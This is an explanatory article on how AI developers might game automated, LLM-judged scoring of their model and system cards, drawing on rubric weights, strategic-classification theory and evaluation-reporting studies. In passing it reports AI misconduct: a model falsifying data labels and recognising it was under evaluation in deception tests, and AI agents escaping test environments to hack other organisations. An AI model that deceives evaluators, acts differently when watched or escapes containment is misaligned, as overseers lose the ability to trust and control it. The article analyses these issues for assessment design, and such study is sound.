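# Gaming of Automated Assessments of AI Developers

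## What it means to game an automated assessment of an AI developer

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document about each one. A model card describes the model's intended uses, how the developer tested it, how well it performed and its limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, and *MetaGAI* (2026) notes that sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete. A system card covers the deployed product built around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising that idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, and that a model card alone leaves this risk out. In everyday use the two names overlap, and the documents have grown longer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong forum review of Anthropic's system card for those two models, calls it a model card and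 says it is more than 200 pages long.

An automated assessor is software, usually built on language models, that reads a developer's documents and gives them a score or a verdict on compliance. It can get through a document in minutes. It works from a rubric, a list of items to look for and the points each is worth. The grader is often an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to mark a text against the rubric. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the public documentation of 50 models this way for less than $3 in total. At that price almost anyone can grade the whole industry, so developers have to expect software to assess their documents.

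Some developers will write their documents to suit an automated assessment. Gaming means raising a score without improving what the score should measure. A developer improves when it raises the score by changing the underlying practice, for instance by running a safety test it had not run before. Companies do both, through staff who decide what to test, what to publish and how to word it. AI researchers also use "gaming" for a separate problem, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) distinguishes a developer deliberately building a system that behaves differently under test from a model adapting to a test without anyone directing it to.

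### From a test to a score

A safety claim becomes a number in four stages: practice, document, retrieval and score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a claim about deception that illustrates these stages.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, tested a near-final version of the model for three days in six environments designed to draw out strategic deception and sabotage. In one of them, a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

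OpenAI then wrote up the test in two paragraphs, one giving the counts and the other reporting that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

An assessor may retrieve passages from a system card without ever reading the whole card. Mamirov and colleagues built software that writes search queries for each rubric item, sends them to a commercial search service and gets back chunks of text from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the retrieved text as "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent". The majority label and the item's weight determine the points. "Deception Behaviors" carries 4 points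 out of 100.

A developer can act at any of these stages. It can improve the practice by adding a test or paying for a longer one, or it can choose a test that its model will pass easily. When it writes the document, it decides whether to keep Apollo's caveat. It can also influence retrieval by repeating a claim in a blog post and a repository, which gives the search more to find, and by choosing its headings carefully. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they analysed, with information on usage alone under 97 of them, so whether a search finds a section may depend on whether its heading matches the rubric's wording. Finally, a developer that knows the scoring weights can concentrate on the items worth the most points, a risk that Mamirov and colleagues concede.

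Distortion can also be unintentional. OpenAI's card gives the 0.17% figure and its caveat in separate paragraphs. If a search returned only the paragraph with the figure, the judges would see a much more reassuring result than the one Apollo reported.

### Five responses to a missing test

Together, the 50 models in *AI Transparency Atlas* lost more points on deception than on any other item, 148 out of a possible 200. Suppose a developer's card has nothing on deceptive behaviour, and the developer knows that a machine will score the next edition. The developer has five broad options.

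| Response | What the developer does | What appears in the next card |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Runs a deception test for the first time | The method, results and limits of the new test |
| Honest disclosure | Digs out a test it ran months ago | The full results, bad ones included |
| Selective disclosure | Digs out the same test | Only the environments in which the model did well |
| Rewording | Runs no test and finds no new facts | A longer section, under the rubric's own heading, made from general statements in the old card |
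| False statement | Runs no test | Results of a test that never took place |

Rewording is the clearest case of gaming, though selective disclosure and false statements also raise a score without making anything safer. The five can look much alike to an assessor, since the judges see only text. Mamirov and colleagues offer three defences. Their rubric gives less credit to surface-level statements than to specific methods, results and limitations, which should catch lazy rewording but does nothing against a well-written falsehood. They also rely on agreement among three judges, but all three read the same retrieved text, so their agreement adds no evidence that a test took place. Comparison with other developers and with earlier cards is the most promising defence, but it exposes a result that one company leaves out only when its rivals publish theirs.

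Every sentence in a selective disclosure can be true. If OpenAI had printed Apollo's counts and cut the paragraph that followed, a fact-checker would have found no error. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report on it is selective, and that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what the report contains. The paper also scores 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, from 0 to 2 on their reporting of each of nine kinds of context. The average was 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Because omissions are so common, it is hard to tell whether a missing caveat is strategic or just standard practice in the field.

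### The disputed middle

Honest disclosure is the hardest of the five to classify because it raises the score without making the model safer. The extra points are unearned if the score is meant to measure safety. But if it is meant to measure transparency, the developer has done what the index is supposed to encourage, and calling that gaming would be unfair. Mamirov and colleagues want providers to look up their own gaps on a live dashboard and fill them. Publication also lets outsiders criticise tests they otherwise wouldn't know about.

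Rewording can also be legitimate. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a tool that reorganises existing model cards into a standard template, tried on 48 cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The tool is meant to make models easier to find and compare without adding facts about them. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication. It renamed one measure, removed a chart that had caused confusion, and added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The note on those changes mentions no new test, but the edits gave readers a more accurate picture. It seems fairest to call a rewrite gaming when it raises the score without leaving a careful reader better informed.

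A developer can add a new test without improving its evaluations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a checklist for judging evaluations, and one criterion is whether an evaluation distinguishes strategic deception from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A developer that ran a low-effort sycophancy test and reported the result under the heading "Deception" would have changed its practice but still would not have tested for strategic deception.

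An assessment can also discourage developers from reporting bad news. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. A rubric for completeness would give the same points to either rating. If the rubric rewarded reassuring conclusions instead, it would have penalised Anthropic for the change, and other developers would have seen that reporting a higher risk lowers their score.

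### Goodhart's law and construct validity

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Gasser and colleagues trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Their examples include schools that teach to the test and programmers who write long, repetitive code when their managers count lines. They also cite Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it.

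A detailed section on deception in a safety document is decent evidence of serious testing when no one awards points for it, because a company without results has little reason to write one. If an assessment began awarding points for the section, companies without results would have a reason to include it. More safety documents would then contain the section, and its presence would be weaker evidence of serious testing.

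Gasser and colleagues hold that such decay is inevitable under enough pressure. Their cases show that it happens, but not how fast or how far it goes, and the law does not imply that every scored company will cheat. Much depends on how the cost of writing a convincing section compares with the cost of running the test, a comparison that the theory of strategic classification formalises. If running the test is the cheapest way to get the points, the scoring gives companies a reason to run it, which benefits the public.

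Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things nobody can verify directly, such as personality, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 statement of the principle and applies it to AI. It says that abstract qualities such as mathematical ability have no definite metric, unlike length, which a ruler can measure. The safety of a company's practices is also an abstract quality with no definite metric.

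Psychologists break the question into parts that also apply well here. Content validity concerns coverage. The rubric in *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 45 points to disclosures about critical risks and safety evaluations and 4 to risk mitigation, so it gives far more weight to what a developer found than to what the developer did in response. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, such as the findings of inspectors who have seen the company's records. A score also needs discriminant validity, which it would lack if it mostly tracked the size of the company's writing staff. Predictive validity, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds to the list, would require that high scorers have fewer serious incidents later.

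In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues graded reports only on thoroughness, so a report that openly stated and justified the lack of any review would earn full marks for review. That score is a sound measure of candour, but a reader who took it as a measure of audit quality would be badly wrong, even though nobody had gamed it. A score can have poor construct validity from the day it appears, whereas Goodhart's law describes how an initially valid score can lose validity later.

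Past AI measurement gives little reason to assume that scores start out as good measures. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that listed nine systemic problems, including misaligned incentives, gaming, and tests that don't measure what they are meant to. These findings concern tests of models, but scores for developers' documents are newer, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more reliable.

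### Why a developer cares about its score

Reputation is the most immediate reason for a developer to game an assessment. Mamirov and colleagues published a chart that names providers, with xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80% and most others below 60%. Another reason is to win customers. Hospitals, schools and public agencies have little ability to examine a model's risks themselves, and Gasser and colleagues observe that organisations choosing among AI tools want ratings they can compare. Neither work measures how much a score affects sales or goodwill, so the size of these incentives is a matter of judgement.

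The European Union has gone furthest in spelling out the legal stakes. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). All these providers must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control.

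In the Commission's published text of the Act, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One of the grounds is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which covers selective disclosure as well as false statements. However, the clause is about the Commission's requests for information, and a system card on a public website does not clearly count as a reply to such a request.

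Unlike an assessor working from public text, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, which Article 92 allows when the information the Office has gathered is insufficient. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, of 20 July 2026, specifies that access may extend to the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

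None of these three articles mentions automated scoring, and a low automated score carries no penalty by itself. The first major cases under the new powers also stem from security incidents rather than automated scores. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

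Staff to do that assessing are scarce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget apparently inadequate for its coming enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Software that reads system cards of more than 200 pages for a few cents each has clear appeal for a supervisor in that position.

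## How current automated scorers turn documents into grades

Researchers and industry groups have built several working automated scorers. AI Transparency Atlas is the easiest to analyze because Mamirov and colleagues published both its procedure and the points it assigns.

For each rubric item, the majority label from the three judges decides the points. "Detailed" means substantive and specific information, "Mentioned" means something superficial or vague, and "Absent" means nothing relevant. Mamirov and colleagues give no rule for cases where all three judges choose different labels.

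The rubric divides its 100 points among eight sections. Their items range from the model's architecture to its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules.

| Section | Points | Items | Most valuable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Evaluation | 25 | 9 | Deception, hallucinations, jailbreaks, disallowed content (4 each) |
| Critical Risk | 20 | 5 | Cyber risk; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk (5 each) |
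| Model Details | 15 | 9 | Architecture (4) |
| Model Data | 15 | 3 | Training dataset (7) |
| Intended Use | 10 | 3 | Primary uses (5) |
| Model Inputs and Outputs | 6 | 3 | All equal (2 each) |
| Implementation and Sustainability | 5 | 3 | Hardware, software (2 each) |
| Risk Mitigations | 4 | 1 | Risk mitigation (4) |

These items add up to 36, the number of rows in the paper's table, but its text mentions 23 subsections. The paper reports separate losses for deception, hallucinations and child safety, so the software must have scored at least those rows separately. The mismatch may be a drafting error, but it leaves some doubt about exactly what the software scored.

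### What a vague sentence earns

Suppose a developer's card has nothing on deception, hallucinations or child safety, three of the gaps that lose the most points across the 50 models. Filling all three would add 12 points, while a figure for energy use, which someone has to measure or estimate, would add 1. If the developer responds by running three new safety tests, the weights have worked as intended. The least work that would earn the same 12 points depends on how much credit a "Mentioned" label gets.

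Mamirov and colleagues write that surface-level statements receive lower scores than full disclosures, but they don't say how much lower. The project's website, also called AI Transparency Atlas, describes a different rule. An item earns its full value if the information is present and zero if it is absent, and "There are no partial scores". The paper defines "Mentioned" as information that is present but vague, so a vague sentence would earn full marks under the website's rule.

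The published numbers fit the website's rule, at least on partial credit. The 50 models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each item is worth 4 points, so these totals are what one would expect if 37, 31 and 29 models had scored zero and the rest had scored full marks. This is only weak evidence, because if vague statements earned half credit, all three totals would still be multiples of 4 about one time in eight. The website's scores for training data are stronger evidence. The three items there are worth 7, 6 and 2 points, and all eight models on the site's first page have totals of 15, 13 or 9, none of which is possible with half credit on any item.

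Under the website's rule, a card whose only sentence on deception was "We assess our models for deceptive behaviour before release" would earn 4 points, though the sentence names no test and gives no result. OpenAI's full account of Apollo's test, with the counts and the caveat, earns the same. Two similar sentences on hallucinations and child safety would bring the gain to 12 points. A developer that publishes its failures in detail would earn nothing extra and would give its critics something to quote.

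The effect on a real total could be large. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has 4 of the 25 points for safety evaluation on the website, and its section scores add up to 61 out of 100. Adding one vague sentence for each missing safety item would raise the total to 82, about the level of the leading companies in the paper. Nothing suggests that Alibaba has tried this.

The website may describe a simpler version of the software than the paper does, and it lists 48 models instead of 50. The software may also treat "Mentioned" as absent. In that case, a vague sentence would earn no credit, and a developer would need to give enough detail to satisfy two of the three judges.

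### Publishing the best of ten drafts

Cheap scoring helps developers as well as assessors. The project's live dashboard covers published text, but Mamirov and colleagues cite a public code repository, so a developer could probably adapt the software to read unpublished drafts. At under 6 cents a run, the developer could score ten drafts for less than 60 cents and publish the highest-scoring one.

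The gain from doing so depends on what kind of error the scorer makes. The score of a draft can be written as

score = q + d + r

where q is the score the draft deserves and d is an error that the draft's own wording, headings and order cause. The last term, r, is an error from chance, such as the randomness in a language model's output. If the same draft goes through the software twice, d stays the same and r changes.

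Suppose that ten drafts report the same facts equally well, that r is zero, and that d follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 4-point figure is a modest assumption, since four items worth 4 points each would produce it if the wording of each had an even chance of tipping the judges from "absent" to "present". The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring draft scores on average about 6 points too high (4 × 1.54 = 6.2). The official assessor, using the same software, will make the same error on that draft, so the developer keeps the 6 points.

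| Drafts scored | Average gain in points | Most it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | $0.12 |
| 5 | 4.7 | $0.30 |
| 10 | 6.2 | $0.60 |
| 100 | 10.0 | $6.00 |

Six points would be enough to change a ranking. On the website's section scores, GPT-5 totals 87 and Gemini 3 Pro totals 86.

The result is different if all the error is r. The best of the ten private scores will still be about 6 points too high, but only because that draft had a lucky run. When the official assessor scores the published draft, the software draws a new r, which is zero on average and has no connection with the developer's choice. The expected official score is simply q, and the developer has gained nothing. (It would gain if it could have the official scoring repeated and keep the best result.)

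Real scorers probably make both kinds of error. If σ_d and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two, the average gain from ten drafts is

1.54 × σ_d² / √(σ_d² + σ_r²)

If the overall spread is still 4 points but the variance is split evenly, the gain falls by half, to about 3 points. The developer can raise the gain to about 4 points, for less than $6, by scoring each draft ten times and comparing averages, since averaging removes most of r.

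This calculation may overstate the undeserved gain because it assumes that the drafts are equally good. A draft that is easier for a language model to process may also be clearer to people, in which case the developer deserves part of the gain. Staff would also have to check the chosen draft for accuracy. But a language model can produce ten versions of a few scored passages in minutes, and no one outside the company would know that the other nine existed.

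### The defences in the paper

Mamirov and colleagues warn about a provider that concentrates on the heavily weighted safety sections and neglects the rest. Yet their example of the dashboard's benefits is a provider that sees its low marks for jailbreaks and child safety and prioritizes those. The two providers behave in much the same way and differ in whether any testing follows.

According to the website's account of the scoring, the first of their three defences, lower credit for vague statements, does not exist. The strength of the second, the vote among three judges, depends on why the judges make mistakes. If each judge mislabels 10% of items independently, the majority will be wrong on about 3%. If all three are misled by the same confident phrasing, or all miss a passage that the search failed to return, the majority will be wrong as often as a single judge. Voting therefore reduces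 r but leaves most of d. This slightly helps a developer comparing ten drafts, because a steadier score makes it easier to tell which draft the software tends to score highest.

The third defence, comparison, would fail if most companies added the same vague sentences, because none of those companies would stand out. The study also can't compare a provider's documents with its earlier ones, because it used a single snapshot. Mamirov and colleagues intend to add tracking across model versions.

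The paper reports no adversarial test, in which someone tries to raise a score without adding facts. A researcher could run one cheaply by telling a language model to rewrite the 50 models' documentation without adding information, then scoring everything again for another $3.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves less room for persuasive wording. It covers published test results, whereas the Atlas covers documentation in general. In June 2026, the system held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Language models do part of the preparation by writing descriptions of the benchmarks from public sources. Fixed formulas then produce four signals: whether an outsider has the settings needed to repeat the test, how fully the benchmark's documentation covers a standard list of fields, who reported the result,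 and whether different reports agree.

The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives a reproducibility formula that covers eight setup items, such as the maximum length of the model's output and the version of the testing software. A result gets a warning flag if any applicable item is undisclosed. Most items have several possible fields, and an entry in any one of them counts as disclosure. The decoding item, for example, covers the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word, including temperature, top-p and top-k. A developer that reported only top-k would clear this item, although an outsider would usually need the temperature as well to repeat the test.

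The completeness score is an average over 28 fields. A filled field scores 1, an empty one scores 0, and a field with two of its four parts filled scores 0.5. The score doesn't measure whether an entry is true or useful. Reuel and colleagues concede that the machine-written benchmark descriptions have a related weakness, because accurate content passes validation even if it leaves out something more important.

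Developers can follow published guidance to raise their figures. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* explains how to read the "DOCUMENTED" percentage on a model's page, calls most gaps "cheap to close" and provides a checklist for closing them. Much of the checklist consists of honest, useful disclosures, such as the temperature setting, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the test. One entry, arranging independent evaluation of the main claims, requires a change in practice and takes far more work than filling in a field.

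The coalition assigns no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. Without a pass mark, developers have no threshold to aim for, although readers may still compare the percentages shown on each model's page. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, even though the score measures only the documentation. They say they cannot fully prevent that misreading.

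Developers also control little of the record. Of the 213 results for GPT-5 in June, 186 came from third parties, and OpenAI could not change those by rewriting its own documents. Independent results can also expose an inflated claim, but they need careful reading. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because they set up the test differently. Most claims cannot be compared in this way, because only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party.

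The project's headline figure also shows how a change in the rules can look like progress. In June, 96.5% of results lacked at least one required setting. By November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* put the share with an undisclosed setup item at 78%. Between the two counts, the coalition replaced a short list of required settings with the eight items, most of which a developer can satisfy in several ways, and the collection grew from about 50,000 scores to 134,652. Because of these changes, the drop is not evidence that developers now report more.

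### Scorers that look beyond the document

Some scorers examine evidence that is harder to change with words. In *Codecard*, Bahiru and Kakadiaris combine a language model with rule-based checks to grade the source code of AI projects. They tried this scorer on 12 public repositories, and each report includes recommendations for raising the score. A three-person panel set the weights. In the testing section, it gave written descriptions of tests the lowest weight, reasoning that a description does not ensure that anyone runs the tests. A coverage report showing that tests exercise at least 80% of the code gets twice that weight.

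Other thresholds in the same rubric are easy to meet without improving the project. A project gets full marks for comments if they make up at least 20% of its lines, half marks if they make up at least 10%, and nothing below that. A developer whose project is at 9% could get full marks in an afternoon by having a language model comment every function, whether or not the comments helped anyone.

RiskRubric.ai also tests the models themselves. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, says it grades more than 40 models from A to F, using over 1,000 reliability prompts, over 200 adversarial prompts and a review of the model card for each. Training disclosures and licence terms count towards transparency, one of six components. A better-written card might raise the transparency score, but would not stop the model from failing an adversarial prompt. Document-only scoring lacks this protection,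 though it costs far less and needs no access to the model.

### Use by regulators

No regulator appears to grade AI developers' documents by machine, though *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports growing interest in the approach. The closest case in the public sector comes from Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned company that serves public authorities and has no supervisory powers over AI developers. Its study, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), compared 39 models for use in public administration, partly through 21 transparency questions. All but one of these questions are based on the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Two staff members scored each answer from 0 to 2, using developers' websites, model cards and technical papers.

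An automated agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same questions as a check. Its scores differed from the human ones in 27.4% of cases, and a team member reviewed each of those and corrected the score where necessary. The paper does not report how often the person or the agent was right. A document written to score well with the software would gain little here, because a disagreement sends the question back to a person. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was even more cautious. It built a scoring agent as an experiment but let no AI system propose or set a published score.

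Regulators do use language models for other work. IT Brief UK reported that four British regulators, including the competition and data protection authorities, now regularly use generative AI in analysis, supervision and enforcement. In the United States, the FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has given its staff AI agents to help with tasks that include reviewing products before they reach the market. The agency said more than 70% of its staff were already using Elsa, an earlier language-model tool.

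Elsa is optional for staff and has reportedly cited studies that do not exist, but companies are getting advice on how to write for it. The law firm Fox Rothschild suggests they consider whether their submissions are "AI-ready", with consistent terminology, tighter cross-references and conclusions clearly linked to the data. These changes would also help human reviewers, and companies can make them without running another test.

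## Strategic classification: how a known scoring rule changes the documents it scores

A developer that knows how an automated assessor awards points has reason to change its document whenever the extra points are worth more than the effort and expense of getting them. Strategic classification, the study of scoring rules whose subjects know the rule and respond to it, models this trade-off mathematically. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its standard model. Spam filtering motivated an earlier version by Brückner and Scheffer (2011), according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020).

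Hardt and colleagues open with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so an admissions office might give credit for books. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books nobody reads. The number of books then becomes a much weaker predictor of how well a child will do at school.

### The game and its solution

The assessor, here the organisation that runs the scoring software, moves first. It publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects any document. Each developer then replaces its original document x with the document x′ that maximises

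f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the value of the verdict and c(x, x′) is the cost of turning x into x′. This choice is the developer's best response. The assessor wants the verdict that the original x deserved, whatever the developer has since done to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a move and the other responds.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the assessor can do almost as well as any rule allows if costs are separable, which means that they have the form

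c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function and work like a price tag on each document. A household with 50 books that wants 100 pays for the extra 50, and moving to a cheaper document is free. If acceptance is worth v, a developer finds it worthwhile to get accepted when

c₁(x) > (price of the cheapest accepted document) − v

Nothing else about the rule affects who passes. A rubric with 36 items and elaborate weights would pass the same developers as a rule that accepts every document above a certain level of difficulty to produce. The assessor therefore only has to choose that threshold, which it can do by trying different ones on developers whose correct verdicts it already knows.

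An assessor should therefore find out how little work it takes to write a document that passes. Adding items to the rubric would increase that work very little if a vague sentence could satisfy each one, as the AI Transparency Atlas website's scoring rule seems to allow.

The separable form is restrictive, however. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that, for any two documents, this form makes it free to change one into the other in at least one direction. Imagine one system card with a good section on cyber risk and nothing on biological risk, and another with the reverse. Turning either card into the other takes work, but separable costs subtract the value of the deleted section from the work of adding the new one. Hardt and colleagues show that, for general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large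 case.

They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one, even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was far off and the spammers gamed only a little. An assessor may therefore need only rough cost estimates, at least where it has plenty of past cases to learn from.

### A pass mark of 60

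Suppose documents score from 0 to 100. A developer's honest score is what its document would get if the staff described their practices plainly, without considering the scorer. Developers with honest scores of 60 or above deserve to pass. Every developer gains 10 units from passing and loses 1 unit for each point it adds to its honest score. A developer that would break even by raising its score enough to pass does so.

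At a pass mark of 60, a developer with an honest score of 55 spends 5 units to reach the mark and gains 10 by passing. A developer at 50 breaks even, and one at 49 would lose by trying, so it doesn't. Everyone from 50 up therefore passes, including those below 60 who should have failed. The assessor sees no documents scoring between 50 and 60 and a cluster at exactly 60, because developers gain nothing from raising their scores past the mark.

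Raising the mark to 70 restores the right cut-off, since gaining 10 points is worthwhile only for a developer that starts at 60 or above. In general, the assessor should set

pass mark = deserved cut-off + v / k

where v is the value of passing and k is the cost of a point.

But honest developers between 60 and 70 now have to put in extra effort to pass. One at 65 spends 5 units on writing that improves nothing, and one at 60 spends the full 10. The verdicts are right only because deserving developers inflate their documents too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, with a cut-off of 50, in which qualified people also have to make an extra effort to pass.

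### What deserving developers pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the least that each would have to spend to do so:

social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all accepted x′ | x deserves to pass ]

If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the example gives these figures.

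| Pass mark | Lowest honest score that passes | Developers misjudged | Social burden (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 70 | 60 | 0% | 1.25 |
| 75 | 65 | 5% | 2.81 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a broad class of costs. As the pass mark rises, accuracy increases to a peak and then declines, while the burden never falls. A mark above 70 is therefore worse for both accuracy and burden, and between 60 and 70 the assessor has to trade greater accuracy against a heavier burden. Milli and colleagues doubt that either end of that range is usually the right choice. In the example, a mark of 65 removes half the errors for a quarter of the burden of 70. An assessor might still choose 70 if a single undeserved pass could lead to serious harm.

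Some groups bear more of the burden because their applications make them look less qualified than they are. In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant makes grammatical errors because English is their second language, and the employer takes the errors as a sign of carelessness. An AI developer that tests thoroughly but writes its system card in a second language could have the same problem with an automated scorer.

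Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the lending threshold widened the difference between the two groups in the burden of reaching it. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers made an assumption about how hard it is to gain a point.

### Large and small developers

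Now suppose that a large developer, with its own writers and lawyers, pays 0.5 units per added point and a small one pays 2, while passing is still worth 10 units to each. The large developer can then justify adding up to 20 points, and the small one up to 5. If the pass mark is 70, large developers can pass with a starting score of 50, but small ones need 65, so the mark is too lenient for large developers and too strict for small ones.

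| Pass mark | Large developers pass from | Small developers pass from | Large developers wrongly passed | Small developers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 60 | 45 to 60 | None |
| 70 | 50 | 65 | 50 to 60 | 60 to 65 |
| 75 | 55 | 70 | 55 to 60 | 60 to 70 |
| 80 | 60 | 75 | None | 60 to 75 |

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves in general that no single mark is right for both groups. A sensible mark lies between the one that suits the high-cost group (65 here) and the one that suits the low-cost group (80), and every error made by a mark in that range favours the low-cost group. The near-optimal accuracy that Hardt and colleagues prove for a single cost function also no longer holds, even if the costs within each group are separable.

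The two misjudged ranges in the table always add up to 15 points. If large and small developers are equally numerous and evenly spread, changing the mark shifts errors from one group to the other without changing the total. An assessor that worries most about passing an unsafe developer will choose 80, and then the only developers misjudged are small ones with sound practices. At that mark the social burden is 2.5 units for large developers and 10 for small ones.

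Hu and colleagues point out that "cost" here covers more than money, and that a difference in how much groups value passing has the same effect as a difference in their costs. A developer that has a cost of 2 units per point but values a pass at 40 will also add as many as 20 points. So a large AI company with many customers at stake would probably have a stronger incentive to inflate its documents, even if every developer had the same writing costs.

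Separate marks of 80 and 65 would judge everyone correctly. Hu and colleagues exclude this option because their groups differ by characteristics such as race, and decision-makers can rarely apply different rules to such groups. Company size isn't protected in that way. But the assessor would have to know each group's costs, and a large developer might try to qualify for the lower mark by publishing through a small subsidiary.

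Subsidising small developers' costs can leave them worse off. Suppose the assessor sets the pass mark at 65 so that no deserving small developer fails. A free drafting tool then halves small developers' costs to 1 unit per point, and the assessor raises the mark to 70, which still fails none of the deserving ones. A small developer with an honest score of 66 used to pass without spending anything and now has to spend 4 units. Another at 62 used to spend 6 and now spends 8. No small developer gains from the tool, and large developers lose too, because they face a higher mark at the same cost per point. Only the assessor benefits, since it wrongly passes fewer large developers. Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can have this effect, though they don't always.

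*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses a subsidy that makes genuine improvement cheaper and leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged. A larger subsidy never raises the social cost if the options open to applicants stay fixed. The two results come from different models, but together they support helping small developers pay for safety tests rather than giving them better writing tools.

### When one developer's gaming affects another

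So far, each developer's payoff has depended only on its own document. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add the effect of what others do:

payoff = value of own score − cost of own changes − harm from others' changes

In one version, the harm is a higher risk of an audit. A university may not notice if a few students falsely claim to be top of their class, but it will start checking if many do, which does not harm honest students. In another version, which the paper calls congestion, similar claims use up a shared resource, so honest parties suffer too. AI developers could face congestion if a rubric gave points for outside testing and they all tried to book the same few evaluation groups.

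Higher audit risk lowers the right pass mark. In the earlier case, each extra point costs every developer 1 unit. If widespread inflation makes audits more likely and raises that expected cost to 1.5 units, a developer will add at most 6.7 points, so the right mark falls from 70 to 66.7. If the assessor keeps it at 70, a deserving developer at 62 would need 8 more points, which would cost 12 units, and would give up because passing is worth only 10. Deserving developers would have nothing to fear from an audit if their documents were honest, but a raised pass mark forces them to inflate those documents and exposes them to the same risk as everyone else.

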